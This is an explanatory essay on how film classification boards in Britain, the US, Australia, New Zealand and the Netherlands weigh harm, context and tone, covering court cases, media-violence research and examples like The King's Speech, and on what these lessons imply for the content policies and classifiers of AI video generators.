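# What film classification boards learned about context, tone and harm, and what carries over to AI video generators

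## How film boards and video generators decide what people may see

A film classification board assigns age ratings to films and videos. Depending on the country, it may also require cuts or refuse a rating, and a refusal can keep a work off the market. The British board dates from 1912 and the Australian one from 1917. Their examiners have long had to judge how much violence is suitable for a twelve-year-old, or whether a scene of drug-taking promotes drug use. Companies that run video generators, AI systems that produce video from text, images or other video, now have to answer much the same questions about clips that nobody has seen before.

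A board normally starts work when a distributor, the company that releases a film, submits the finished film and usually pays a fee. Examiners watch the whole film and compare it with a set of criteria. Most films receive an age rating, which states the youngest audience the film suits or may legally reach, and content advice, a short published description of what led to the rating. If a film is too strong for the category the distributor wants, the distributor can often cut it to get the lower rating. If it is too strong for every category, some boards can refuse to rate it, which amounts to a ban.

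According to *What is classification?* by the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), at least two of the board's Compliance Officers usually watch a film intended for cinemas, and a manager approves their recommendation in most cases. A single officer normally handles a disc or a streamed series. A borderline film can be referred as high as the Chief Executive and the President. The officers look for bad language, dangerous behaviour, discrimination, drugs, horror, nudity, sex, violence and sexual violence, but they also weigh context, tone and the effect on the viewer. They consider the format too, because under-age viewing is more likely at home than in a cinema.

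In the United States, parents rate films for the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), the film industry's own rating body. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), a new rater must have a child between five and fifteen, may have no other tie to the entertainment business, and serves for up to seven years. After a screening, each rater hands in a preliminary ballot, which records their view before the others can influence it. The group then discusses the film and agrees on a rating, and each rater writes a final ballot listing the details that require it. CARA's chair can also space out screenings of successive versions of the same film, in case raters stop reacting to a scene they see repeatedly. Companies that pay people to label violent clips all day have a worse version of this problem.

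### Five systems and their legal force

The BBFC is independent and not-for-profit, and the legal force of its ratings depends on how a film reaches the viewer. According to the BBFC's *What We Do*, the board rates cinema films on behalf of the local authorities that license cinemas, and it rates discs under the Video Recordings Act 1984. It works with streaming services and mobile networks under voluntary arrangements. A shop therefore breaks the law if it sells a 15-rated disc to a 13-year-old, but a streaming service doesn't break the law by offering the same film without seeking a BBFC rating. Councils can overrule the board's cinema ratings and occasionally do. Belfast City Council, for example, let accompanied children under 15 see *The Batman* (2022), which the BBFC had rated 15.

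| BBFC category | Who may see or buy the work |
|---|---|
| U | Everyone |
| PG | Everyone, though some scenes may not suit young children |
| 12A | Cinema only: children under 12 need an adult with them |
| 12 | Home video: nobody under 12 may buy or rent it |
| 15 | Nobody under 15 |
| 18 | Nobody under 18 |
| R18 | Adults only, through licensed sex shops or specially licensed cinemas; for sexually explicit works |

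CARA's ratings have no legal force. They run from G, for all ages, through PG and PG-13 to R, which requires children under 17 to be with a parent or adult guardian, and NC-17, which admits no one aged 17 or under. Studios that belong to the Motion Picture Association must submit every film they plan to show in American cinemas. Anyone else may reject a rating and release the film unrated. Under CARA's rules, a rating is not a judgement of a film's quality or social value. CARA's stated purpose is to reflect the current values of the majority of American parents, so whether a rating is right depends on parental opinion.

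The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of 1,502 parents surveyed called the ratings accurate and 91 per cent found them helpful. The rating body released the survey itself, and the sample included only families who had watched a film in the previous six months. The figures are decent evidence that these parents are satisfied, but not that the ratings protect children, which is harder to measure.

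Australian law goes much further and generally requires films to be classified before release, according to *What are the ratings?* from Australian Classification, the government's classification service. The Queensland Government's *Enforcing classification laws* adds that selling, screening or advertising an unclassified film to the public is normally an offence. The three lowest ratings, G, PG and M, are advisory, while MA 15+ and R 18+ are legally binding. Children under 15 need a parent or guardian with them for an MA 15+ film, and nobody under 18 may see an R 18+ film. The Classification Board does not order cuts, but it can refuse to classify a film, which makes it illegal to sell or show. Australian Classification's *Classification Board and Review Board annual report 2023 2024* explains that the board must follow a National Classification Code agreed to by federal, state and territory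 ministers.

New Zealand divides the work between two bodies. The Film and Video Labelling Body handles the easy cases, largely by copying foreign ratings. According to the Classification Office's *Films*, a film rated G, PG or M in Australia automatically gets the same rating in New Zealand. If it has no Australian rating, an unrestricted British one serves as the basis. Films that may need an age restriction go to the Classification Office, which its page *Our role* describes as an independent Crown entity, a public body at arm's length from central government. The Film and Video Labelling Body notes that the Office's restrictions are legally enforceable. The Office's bans also apply at home, since making, downloading or even viewing a banned film is an offence.

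New Zealand's Classification Office handles an unusually wide range of material. Police, customs officers and courts can send it items, and it has classified T-shirts and campervans. The law defines a film as any "material record of visual moving images" that someone could later display, which would seem to include a generated clip saved to a phone. The office also has to justify its decisions more than most boards do. According to its guide *The classification process*, staff must balance statutory criteria of harm against the right to freedom of expression, give the submitter written reasons, and enter each decision in a public register.

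In the Dutch system, Kijkwijzer ("viewing guide"), the industry does the rating. The Netherlands Institute for the Classification of Audiovisual Media (NICAM), which broadcasters, distributors and retailers set up with government help, trains some of the companies' employees as coders. According to Kijkwijzer, a coder watches the work and answers sixty questions online about its content, and a computer program then calculates the rating. Better Internet for Kids' *Viewing guide Dutch audiovisual classification system* lists seven ratings, from all ages up to 18. NICAM checks random samples. Viewers can complain, and an independent committee can correct a rating and penalise the company responsible.

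This self-regulation is backed by law. The Dutch Media Act requires broadcasters and on-demand services to use Kijkwijzer, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The protection of minors on VSPs* (2023), and NICAM cites a criminal provision against showing or selling films to children too young for them. NICAM has also made a shorter questionnaire for people who upload videos to sharing platforms. The uploader answers a few questions and immediately gets a rating. Of all the procedures here, this is the closest to what a video generator would need, because the software decides the rating and the uploader only reports what is on the screen. However, the rating cannot take account of anything the questions don't cover.

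### From forbidden subjects to age categories

The oldest of these bodies began as censors, and BBFC first stood for "British Board of Film Censors". Early film stock burned easily, so the Cinematograph Act 1909 required cinemas to hold an annual licence, and local authorities soon used the licences to control what the cinemas showed. The film industry responded by setting up the BBFC as its own central board in 1912. By 1914, only 24 of more than 500 licensing authorities had accepted it as their censor.

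The early board had two certificates, U and A, and both were advisory. It often refused films because of their subject. It rejected *Battleship Potemkin* in 1926 as Bolshevist propaganda, and in 1934 it rejected a Betty Boop cartoon that treated Hell as comedy. It kept *The Wild One*, about a motorcycle gang, out of British cinemas from 1954 to 1967 because the censors thought it encouraged crime. Hollywood's prohibitions were written in the Motion Picture Production Code, which a film essentially either met or did not. Joan Graves, in *Celebrating 50 Years of Movie Ratings*, describes the Code as an outline of what was morally acceptable and unacceptable in films made between 1930 and 1968.

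In 1968 the American film industry replaced the Code with ratings. Graves, who chaired CARA when she wrote, presents the change as a way to inform parents while keeping the government out of film-making. She had an interest in presenting it that way, but government interference was a real threat, since some states had continued to censor films. Britain changed its system more gradually. From 1951, an X certificate barred everyone under 16. In 1970 the board raised that limit to 18 and added a separate category that barred children under 14, and in 1982 it introduced PG, 15, 18 and R18. It added a 12 certificate in 1989, which 12A replaced in cinemas in 2002.

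Australia's history suggests why enforceable age limits and lighter censorship went together. Until 1971 its ratings, including the one for adults only, were advisory. Children could buy a ticket to any film, so the censors kept cutting films they had already marked as unsuitable for children. Once cinemas had to turn children away, the censors had much less reason to cut. The BBFC's treatment of *Django*, a violent Italian western, followed the same course. The British board first refused the film, then passed it uncut at 18 in 1993 and lowered the rating to 15 in 2004. This precedent is awkward for a company that cannot tell how old its users are, because the company is in roughly the same position as the early censors.

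Published criteria have largely replaced the lists. The BBFC now bases every decision on public guidelines, which it updates every four to five years, according to its *Our Classification Guidelines*. Fixed rules remain for the worst material and for a few things that are easy to spot, and examiners use judgement for the rest. New Zealand law still names activities, among them the sexual exploitation of children and extreme violence, and bans any work that promotes or supports them. CARA's rules still require any film with drug use to be rated PG-13 or above, at least initially.

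### The parts of a generator's safety system

Someone using a video generator types a request, perhaps uploads a picture, and gets back a short clip, without a distributor submitting it or an examiner watching it. The company that runs the generator is responsible for a written policy and the software that applies it, which take the place of the board.

The policy sets out what users may make. Like modern film classification, it commonly has two layers. It bans some content outright, such as sexual material involving children, but for a much larger range of content, the answer depends on how the clip treats its subject. If a user wants a stabbing scene for a horror short, for example, the policy might allow the stabbing but rule out lingering detail of the wound. Somebody then has to turn "lingering detail" into an instruction that software can apply millions of times.

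An input check reviews the request before the generator runs. Usually a classifier (a model trained to sort items into categories) scores the text for each kind of forbidden content, or a language model reads the request alongside the policy and decides whether to allow it. This check can use the user's words, including any stated purpose, but there are no images to review yet, and the same sentence may produce a bloodless kitchen scene or a revolting one.

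An output check examines the finished clip, typically by running classifiers over a sample of frames and over the soundtrack. It can detect blood that the user didn't request. But the clip alone gives little evidence of its purpose, and a few frames from a horror film may look much like a few from footage of a real attack. Developers who use both checks do so partly because the two draw on different information.

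Film boards have a rough counterpart to the input check. CARA's chair may look at a script in advance and advise the producer on the likely rating. The advice is not binding, and CARA issues a rating only after its raters have viewed the completed film. An input check has more power. When it blocks a request, no clip is made, so nobody can look at the result and decide that the software was wrong.

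Sharing rules apply after a clip has been generated. A company may let a user keep a clip privately but bar it from a public feed, limit it to adult accounts, or label it as AI-generated. It may also take a clip down after complaints. These rules serve some of the same purposes as age categories for films, provided that the company knows who is watching.

Finally, the company tests the system by collecting requests or clips, labeling each one as allowed or forbidden under the policy, and counting two kinds of error. A missed violation is forbidden material that gets through, and an over-refusal is a request or video that the policy allows but the system blocks. The two errors need separate rates, with missed violations measured as a share of everything forbidden and over-refusals as a share of everything allowed.

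A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a check that screens requests. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 requests break the policy. A check that misses 10 per cent of these violations stops 45 and lets 5 through. If it also blocks 4 per cent of the 950 allowed requests, it wrongly refuses 38. Nearly half of its 83 refusals are then mistakes, although it is right more than 95 per cent of the time. The company can make the check less strict to refuse fewer allowed requests, but with the same classifier it will generally miss more violations.

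Both rates also depend on the labels. If the policy forbids "graphic violence" without defining the term, two careful people may well label the kitchen stabbing differently, and the error rates will partly measure their disagreement. A more exact account of what makes one stabbing acceptable and another not would help here, while better software would not. Film boards have been writing and revising such accounts for decades, under the headings of harm, context, tone, realism and the age of the audience. The question is which of these notions a company can write into a generator's policy and into a rubric (a written set of questions and scale points that a person or a model uses to grade a video), and which work only for a finished film with a known audience.

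## What the boards mean by harm, and how good the evidence is

Boards justify most of their restrictions by pointing to harm, but they use the word for several different things. Suppose a 13-year-old boy watches a gang film in which men beat another man to death and laugh about it. His grandmother sees the scene and finds it disgusting, which is offence. The boy may sleep badly for a week, which is distress. He may kick somebody at school the next day, which is harm done by a viewer. Or he may do nothing, but find beatings slightly funnier than before. The BBFC counts this last change as moral harm, and if enough boys changed in the same way, it would harm society too.

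It matters which of these harms a rule is meant to prevent. A warning prevents most offence, because an adult who knows what is coming can watch something else. Parents can usually tell when a film has frightened their child, so a board can learn about distress by asking them. If films cause much violence by viewers, it should show up in crime figures. Moral harm is the hardest to check, because a person can become more callous without anybody noticing. All of these are harms to viewers. A film board can mostly leave out harm to the people on screen, because they are actors who agreed to be there, but a generator can put real people into a clip without their consent.

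Australia's National Classification Code treats offence separately from harm. It seeks to protect minors from material likely to "harm or disturb" them, and everyone from offensive material they did not ask to see. On that view, a user who asks a generator for a severed head and gets one has no complaint about offence, but someone who comes across the clip in a public feed may. The Dutch system rates fear separately from violence, so a film can get a higher rating for frightening children even if nobody in it gets hurt.

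The BBFC's 2024 guidelines group more kinds of harm together, including harm that viewers may do, moral harm and possible harm to society. Their examples are desensitising viewers to violence, weakening their empathy, encouraging anti-social attitudes or a dehumanised view of other people, feeding unhealthy fantasies, and eroding a sense of moral responsibility. For children, the Board adds damage to social and moral development, a distorted sense of right and wrong, and a reduced capacity for compassion.

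Few of the harms on this list can be witnessed directly. To show that a film had weakened empathy, a researcher would need a way to measure empathy, a similar group who had not seen the film, and enough time to see whether the effect lasted. No board can do that before a film comes out. An examiner who writes that a scene may desensitise viewers is making an informed guess based on how the scene presents violence.

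### How harm became a legal test

Britain had no law on video recordings when video recorders went on sale in 1978. According to the BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act*, the big distributors at first held back because they feared losing cinema takings. That left the market to small companies selling cheap horror and pornography, including films the Board had cut or refused for cinemas. In 1982, titles such as *Cannibal Holocaust* and *The Driller Killer*, and their lurid advertising, provoked a campaign against "video nasties". The Director of Public Prosecutions responded by listing tapes he thought might be obscene.

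This remedy was clumsy because the authorities could prosecute a tape only after its release, and one court might condemn a film that another had cleared. In one raid, police seized the Dolly Parton musical *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, believing it was pornographic. Software that judges a video by the wording of the request can make the same mistake.

Politicians of both main parties wanted a law to regulate videos. According to the media scholar Julian Petley's *New Labour versus Horny Catbabe*, a Labour backbencher made the first attempt in December 1982. His bill would have stopped shops renting adult tapes to children, but it failed, and a Conservative member's bill became the Video Recordings Act 1984. The Act made ratings compulsory for nearly all videos and required the Board to consider that people would watch them at home. It gave the Board broad discretion over what else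 to consider and contained no specific test of harm.

Parliament added a harm test to the law in 1994. The year before, two ten-year-old boys had murdered the toddler James Bulger, and newspapers had blamed the horror film *Child's Play 3*, although nobody ever established a connection. The *Video Recordings Act 1984, Section 4A* (1994) requires the Board to have "special regard" to any harm that a video may cause to potential viewers "or, through their behaviour, to society". It covers harm from how a video deals with crime, illegal drugs, violence, horror or sex.

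The section is worded more carefully than its origins would suggest. It refers to the manner of treatment, so a video's subject alone is not enough reason to refuse it, though early censors often refused films on that basis. A "potential viewer" is anyone likely to see the video if the Board passes it, so the Board has to consider, for example, a 14-year-old who finds an 18-rated disc at home. The harm need only be possible, but it is one factor among others, and the section sets no limit on how much possible harm is acceptable.

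A company could adopt the definition of a potential viewer almost unchanged. Its policy would then depend on who is likely to see a clip, and that group may well differ from the people its terms of service allow to see it. The missing threshold is a bigger problem, and it soon led to a court case involving the BBFC.

### The Board loses an argument about harm

In 1999, the Board refused to give seven very explicit videos R18 certificates, which allow sale in licensed sex shops, unless the distributors made cuts. Britain had only about 80 such shops at the time. The distributors appealed to the Video Appeals Committee, an independent body. Its panel of five included a former public prosecutor, a child psychiatrist, and the novelists Nina Bawden and Fay Weldon. In August 1999, as Petley recounts in *The Censor and the State* (2000), the committee ruled that the Board should pass all seven.

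The High Court's judgment in *R v Video Appeals Committee of British Board of Film Classification* (2000) sets out the Board's case. Robin Duval, the Board's director, argued that there was a realistic risk that children and adolescents would see the tapes. The videos showed sex as the satisfaction of an immediate desire, without affection or responsibility, and treated the other person as an object. An adolescent might think this was normal, especially since a BBFC certificate could look like society's endorsement. Duval admitted that there was "no research in this area". The Board did have evidence from a child psychiatrist with 22 years of clinical experience, who did not have "the slightest doubt" that some young viewers would suffer serious trauma and described a real case.

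All the committee's members agreed that such material could harm children, some of them seriously. But they had no evidence of how many children would see the tapes or how badly the tapes would affect them. The majority concluded that the risk was "on present evidence, insignificant". They also doubted that adults should lose access to something merely because it might harm a child who came across it.

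The Board then asked the High Court to overturn the ruling. By then, the two sides agreed on most of the test. The Board first asks whether a child is likely to see the video. If so, it asks whether the video may harm that child, or harm society through the child's behaviour. If it may, the Board must give the possible harm special regard and weigh it against everything else. The two sides disagreed about what to do when nobody can say how large the harm is.

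The Board argued that the right course was to refuse the video until somebody had measured the risk and shown it to be acceptable. David Pannick, for one of the distributors, replied that it would be very odd if the Board could pass a video whose harm was known but outweighed, yet had to refuse one whose harm was only speculative. Mr Justice Hooper thought that the Board's approach might be perfectly reasonable but was not the only reasonable one, and he dismissed the case. He found that a sensible committee could consider the risk too small to justify a refusal, not that the videos were harmless.

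Pannick's point applies fairly strongly to AI video generators. A company that refuses whatever it cannot show to be safe will refuse most often where it knows least, which is nearly everywhere when the kind of video is new.

After the ruling, the Board rewrote its R18 rules to allow close-up shots of penetration, masturbation and ejaculation (The Independent, *Censor allows more explicit sex videos*). The Home Secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament that he was "extremely disappointed" (Hansard, 2000). He published a consultation paper on protecting children from the videos, and the paper also proposed changes to how the appeals committee recruited its members.

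In a second case, the High Court corrected the committee in the other direction. In 2007, the Board refused to classify *Manhunt 2*, a video game that it described as "unremitting violence towards humans". The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the appeals committee overturned this decision by four votes to three. The High Court then found that the committee had used the wrong test. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, *R (on the application of British Board of Film Classification) v Video Appeals Committee* (2008), the committee had looked for proof of actual harm and had treated a minister's remark about works with a "devastating" effect as a legal requirement. The law requires neither proof of actual harm nor a devastating effect, and a board judging an unreleased game can only estimate its effect. The committee reconsidered and again sided with the developer,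 so the game came out with an 18 rating.

Together, the two rulings require a board to consider harm even if nobody has proved it, but give the board wide discretion over how to respond. Evidence affects how much weight the board should give the harm. In the sex-video case, the committee regretted the lack of systematic research and contrasted this with the large literature on violent images.

### What the research on screen violence found

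In a typical laboratory experiment, researchers randomly assign people to violent or non-violent material and then give them a chance to be unpleasant to someone else. The media psychology division of the American Psychological Association (APA Division 46) lists giving another person hot sauce, ice water or bursts of white noise among the usual measures. Random assignment rules out the possibility that aggressive people chose the violent film. But the effects are short-term, and giving someone hot sauce is much less serious than assaulting them. Division 46 considered it reasonable to debate whether such studies conclusively show even these minor effects.

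Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, usually report a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The review *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* reports a pooled correlation of about 0.2 between violent television and aggression, and similar figures for violent games. Squaring 0.2 gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 4 per cent. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of people who watch more violence than average will also be more aggressive than average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship.

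Some researchers think the case for an effect is strong. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* cites three large meta-analyses of games that all found a positive relationship with aggression. The most comprehensive, by Anderson and colleagues, concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggression and reduce empathy. Proponents argue that some individual studies will inevitably miss the effect because it is typically small.

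The critics reply that the result depends on which studies count as good. Anderson's team reserved its "best practices" label for studies whose comparison group played a game without much violence. *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* points out that this involves a subjective choice, because researchers disagree about what a violent game is. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson goes further and maintains, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, that well-designed studies "almost never find evidence for negative, violent effects". His team reanalysed the APA's own evidence in *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*.

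Longitudinal studies are probably more useful to a film board, because they follow the same children over time and can account for how aggressive each child was at the start. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059. By the same calculation as before, about 52 per cent of those who played violent games more would be more aggressive than average. Ferguson is a committed sceptic about this link, but it is difficult to justify strict ratings with a correlation this small, even if it is entirely causal.

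Two further studies found no link. For *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), Przybylski and Weinstein registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most interesting answer. They interviewed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 about their recent games, and asked an equal number of carers how aggressively the adolescents had behaved in the past month. They used official European and American ratings to measure how violent each game was. The adolescents who played the more violent games were no more aggressive, so in this study the boards' violence ratings did not predict the behaviour that people worry about.

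*Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing the BBFC's list. The researchers had adults play *Grand Theft Auto V* for two months and compared them with adults who played *The Sims 3* or no game. They tested aggression, empathy and sexist attitudes before and after, and found no significant changes. This is reassuring about adults, but the Board's strongest claims are about children, and researchers are unlikely to run the same experiment on young children.

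The evidence on serious violence comes from crime figures. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2008) compared the audiences for violent and non-violent blockbusters from 1995 to 2004 with assaults on the same days. For each extra million people watching violent films, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3 per cent between six in the evening and midnight, and by more in the hours after that. This is probably because violent films attract violent young men, who then spend the evening in a cinema instead of a bar.

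This is compatible with the laboratory experiments, which made a different comparison. They tested whether a violent film makes people more aggressive than a calm one, while Dahl and DellaVigna measured what happens when a violent film replaces whatever else its audience would have done that night. Their study also did not measure effects that build up over years. A follow-up, *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, looked at separate local markets and found that violent crime rose in some, fell in others, and did not change significantly in the rest.

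The APA has changed the emphasis of its position on violent games. *Prospective Investigation of Video Game Use in Children and Subsequent Conduct Disorder* recounts that 230 scholars wrote to the APA in 2013 to warn it against strong statements on media violence. Two years later, the APA passed a resolution linking violent games to aggression. Politicians and journalists cited the resolution as proof that games cause mass shootings, and the APA reviewed it in 2020, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*. The revised position, as quoted in Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*, still describes a "small, reliable association" between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing. But the APA found insufficient evidence that games cause actual violence.

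The American Psychological Association's most recent guidance, *APA Recommendations for Healthy Teen Video Viewing* (2024), is broader and more worried in tone. It links violent and hateful videos to desensitisation, reduced empathy, aggressive thoughts and aggressive behaviour, particularly when someone provokes the teenager. The BBFC also lists desensitisation and reduced empathy. The association adds that teenagers already prone to aggression may react most, so a small average effect could hide a larger effect on a few. It also holds that content matters more than format, in which case research done mostly on film and television would also apply to short generated clips.

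*Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, June 2026) responds to two critics who reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. The dispute is partly about the General Aggression Model, a theory that repeated exposure to violence teaches people aggressive habits of thought. Lacko's team found that their data did not consistently support it. After decades of research, specialists still disagree about whether the same dataset shows an effect, which suggests that the effect is not large.

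The evidence suggests that violent material can make some people slightly more aggressive for a short time. The evidence for lasting effects on the average viewer is much weaker, and there is very little evidence that violent films raise the crime rate. Claims about empathy and moral responsibility remain mostly untested for the ordinary films that boards rate. Research on how films portray suicide is separate, and its findings are more worrying. Boards can't determine from this research whether a stabbing belongs at 12 or at 15. The APA acknowledges that no evidence supports specific age cut-offs within adolescence for particular types of content.

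### What the Board does when the evidence runs out

The BBFC accepts in its guidelines that research and expert opinion can be inconclusive or contradictory, and in those cases it relies on its own experience. It also considers whether broad public opinion would clearly find the material unacceptable for the age group in question. It presumes, however, that adults may choose what they watch, provided that it is legal and not potentially harmful.

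Public opinion therefore strongly influences the standards, as the most recent revision showed. The Board consulted 12,000 people during 2023, according to the BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024). They broadly supported its treatment of violence, but they were more worried than before about how distressing or disturbing some violence could be. Their concern was mainly about distress, and the Board became stricter about such violence without requiring a new study showing that violent films had become more dangerous.

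This invites the objection that the Board takes what people dislike and calls it harm. Its record on explicit sex makes that hard to dismiss, because it changed what it allowed in R18 videos five times in under four years, never because anyone had learned something new about viewers. According to the evidence before the High Court, it loosened its rules early in 1997, after a minister advised that strict rules were feeding the black market. It tightened them that autumn because customs officers, the police and the Home Office feared that courts would find the videos obscene. It began passing more explicit videos again in late 1998 after losing an appeal, stopped in January 1999 when Duval arrived, and relented in 2000 after losing in court.

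The Board has a decent reply, at least for age ratings. It has to rate a film before release, when no study of that film can exist, and waiting for proof would mean letting everyone in. Public opinion is also good evidence about some of what ratings are for. Parents know what has frightened their children, and they are entitled to a view on what a ten-year-old should see even if the film would do no lasting damage. If a rating is too strict, a teenager waits a few years to see a film. A lack of research also does not make a worry foolish. The American Psychological Association now reports that graphic pornography can distort teenagers' understanding of healthy relationships, which is close to what Duval argued in 1999 with no studies to support him.

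The reply is much weaker when a board cuts or bans a film for adults. Parents' opinions about what their children should watch are no guide to what other adults may watch, and a mistake is more serious because the film may never be released. A board making that decision should have firmer grounds than disapproval, such as a dangerous technique that viewers could copy or a crime committed in making the film.

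A generator's refusal is closer to a ban than to an age rating, because the user can't get the clip at any age. A company can still refuse videos because most people find them repellent, since it has no duty to make everything the law allows. But its policy should then give offence as the reason. Otherwise, reviewers must decide whether a clip is "harmful" by guessing about effects that psychologists have failed to settle. They can judge much more confidently whether a wound is shown in close-up or whether the attacker is laughing.

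## When context changes the rating of the same act or word

Classification boards consider both an act and what surrounds it, which they call context. A close-up of a wound does not determine a film's rating by itself, because a surgeon's training video has close-ups of wounds too. The BBFC's 2024 guidelines list several kinds of context, which can be grouped into five.

The setting is where and when the story happens, so a sword fight in a medieval battle differs from a knife fight outside a present-day school. The Board also considers the work's apparent intention and manner, such as whether a character swears at somebody else or at himself. The production date matters because viewers forgive attitudes in an obviously old film that they would resent in a new one. For audience expectation, the Board considers what the public and the film's likely viewers expect at a given rating. It can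 also take account of any special merits of the work as a whole.

An examiner can see the setting and the manner on the screen, but has to learn the production date and the audience's expectations from other sources. A generated clip can look older than it is. If someone asks a video generator for a racist cartoon in the style of the 1940s, the result is still a new cartoon, so the allowance for old films doesn't cover it.

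Australia and New Zealand have written their lists into law. The table shows the matters named in Australia's *Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) Act 1995* and New Zealand's *Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993*.

| Matter | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| The work as a whole | Its general character, including whether it is medical, legal or scientific | Its dominant effect, its character and the impact of the medium |
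| Merit | Literary, artistic or educational merit, "if any" | Any merit, value or importance, including social, cultural and scientific |
| Audience | The people it is intended for or likely to reach | The people or age groups it is intended for or likely to reach |
| Purpose | Not listed | The purpose for which it is intended to be used |
| Public standards | What reasonable adults generally accept as moral, decent and proper | Not listed |

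Neither law mentions the setting or the production date, although the Australian list is not exhaustive. Under the Australian Government's (2012) film guidelines, the storyline or themes may justify strong material, so the same material can fit a category in one film and exceed it in another. New Zealand's law is unusual in making classifiers consider what people will use a film for, while the BBFC mostly infers the intention from the film itself.

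### The same word at 12A and at 18

The BBFC's guidelines also list factors that can raise or lower a rating. A racial insult may get a lower rating if the story condemns it, if the film is set in a period when people talked that way, or if the film is plainly dated and unlikely to appeal to children. It may get a higher rating if it comes with a threat, if the speaker has power over the victim, or if nobody challenges it. Violence tends to get a lower rating in a historical, action or fantasy setting, or when it lacks detail or looks comic. It tends to get a higher rating if the heroes inflict pain, if characters are callous towards the victims or enjoy humiliating them, or if violence looks like the normal way to solve a problem. Several of these factors concern whether a film approves of what it shows.

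Swearing is the clearest example, because the word stays the same while its context changes. The BBFC used to rely on a list of swear words ranked by offensiveness, but it now weighs each word's strength together with its context and tone. It classes the F-word as "strong language" and the C-word as "very strong language".

The BBFC's guide to language describes *23 Walks*, a romance about two older people, which uses the F-word seven times, more than the Board normally permits at 12A. Five of the uses come in one burst, when a man hits a bush with a branch because he is ashamed of his behaviour. The Board passed the film at 12A because he swears at himself, the scene is partly comic, and young teenagers are unlikely to copy a man of his age. In *Gemini Man*, a thriller, a character says "motherfucker" once, quietly, to explain an acronym. The Board would normally rate that word 15, but it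 passed this film at 12A too.

*Moffie*, a drama about conscripts in apartheid South Africa, has ten uses of the C-word, all by a drill sergeant abusing frightened young men. The Board found that the rest of the film, including racism and a suicide, would fit at 15, but gave it an 18 for the language. It had reached a similar decision before. The BBFC's *This Is England* explains that *Veronica Guerin* received an 18 because a drug baron calls an unarmed reporter the C-word while beating her.

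Someone grading a clip could answer most of the questions behind these decisions by watching it, such as whether the speaker is angry, whether the word is aimed at anybody, and whether the target can walk away. But the answers will be less exact than a word count.

### *The King's Speech* in two countries

The British and American boards disagreed over *The King's Speech* (2010), in which George VI tries to overcome a stammer. His therapist encourages him to swear, and the king does so at length. MovieWeb's *The King's Speech Gets a PG-13 Edit* counts fifteen uses of the F-word.

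The BBFC first rated the film 15. Its guidelines at the time allowed only infrequent strong language at 12A, and the film contains fifteen uses. The distributor appealed, and the Board's President and Director looked at the film again. According to the BBFC's statement on the decision, the swearing comes in two isolated scenes, at the therapist's prompting, and is neither aggressive nor directed at anyone. The guidelines also told examiners not to apply the criteria "in an over literal way" if the result would go against audience expectations. The Board lowered the rating to 12A and added the advice "Contains strong language in a speech therapy context".

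In the United States, the same film received an R "for some language". The Motion Picture Association's rules require at least a PG-13 for a single use of one of the "harsher sexually-derived words" as an expletive, and an R for more than one such use or for any use in a sexual sense. A 12-year-old could therefore see the film alone in Britain, while a 16-year-old in America needed a parent or guardian.

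The *Los Angeles Times* column *To the MPAA ratings board, 'The King's Speech' is just as bad* (2010) pointed out that *Saw 3D*, a film full of torture, had received the same R rating. Tom Hooper, who directed *The King's Speech*, complained that CARA had given a PG-13 to a James Bond film in which a torturer beats Bond's testicles. He said no swear word in a film had ever haunted him the way violence had.

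Joan Graves, then head of CARA, replied that the language rule was public and that an exception for one film "would look arbitrary". She added that language was easier to quantify than violence. She also admitted, awkwardly for her argument, that CARA would have handled the Bond scene differently if it had the chance again. CARA had judged the violence in that scene by its overall effect, whereas it rated language by counting words.

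The distributor then made a version to fit the rule. Sperling's *'King's Speech' version gets PG-13 rating* (2011) reported that this version got a PG-13 two days before the Academy Awards. It muted several of the words and replaced others with "shit", according to The Austin Chronicle's *The King's Speech* (2011). American rules normally keep a re-edited film out of cinemas until 90 days after the original has left, to avoid confusing the public, but the Motion Picture Association and the cinema owners' association waived the wait.

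A child who saw the PG-13 version still saw the king's outburst, with some of the sound missing. Muting the words probably wouldn't lower the rating in Britain today, because the BBFC rates a bleeped or disguised word as if the character had spoken it, provided that viewers can tell what it is. Its reason is that its research found people usually recognise the word, and the offence can then be much the same. The BBFC rated *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* PG partly for the expression "a-hole".

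### What each kind of rule gains and loses

A counting rule is predictable, so a film editor can count the F-words before CARA watches the film and remove some to get the rating the studio wants. It is also fair in one sense, because a prestigious drama is allowed no more swear words than a low-budget comedy. But it treats very different uses of a word as the same, so parents get less information from a rating that *The King's Speech* shares with *Saw 3D*.

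A contextual rule can tell those films apart, but then people disagree about whether two films are really different. Stephen Woolley produced *Made in Dagenham*, about working-class women who campaign for equal pay. According to the reviewer Simon Dillon, Woolley had made a similar appeal to the BBFC about the film's swearing and lost. He put the difference down to class. Spiked's *Kings can swear, factoryhands can't* (2010) made the same complaint in its headline. The BBFC could answer that the swearing in *Made in Dagenham* was not part of speech therapy. Still, if a board can waive its usual limit for a film it finds worthwhile, film-makers will reasonably suspect that it values some kinds of people more than others.

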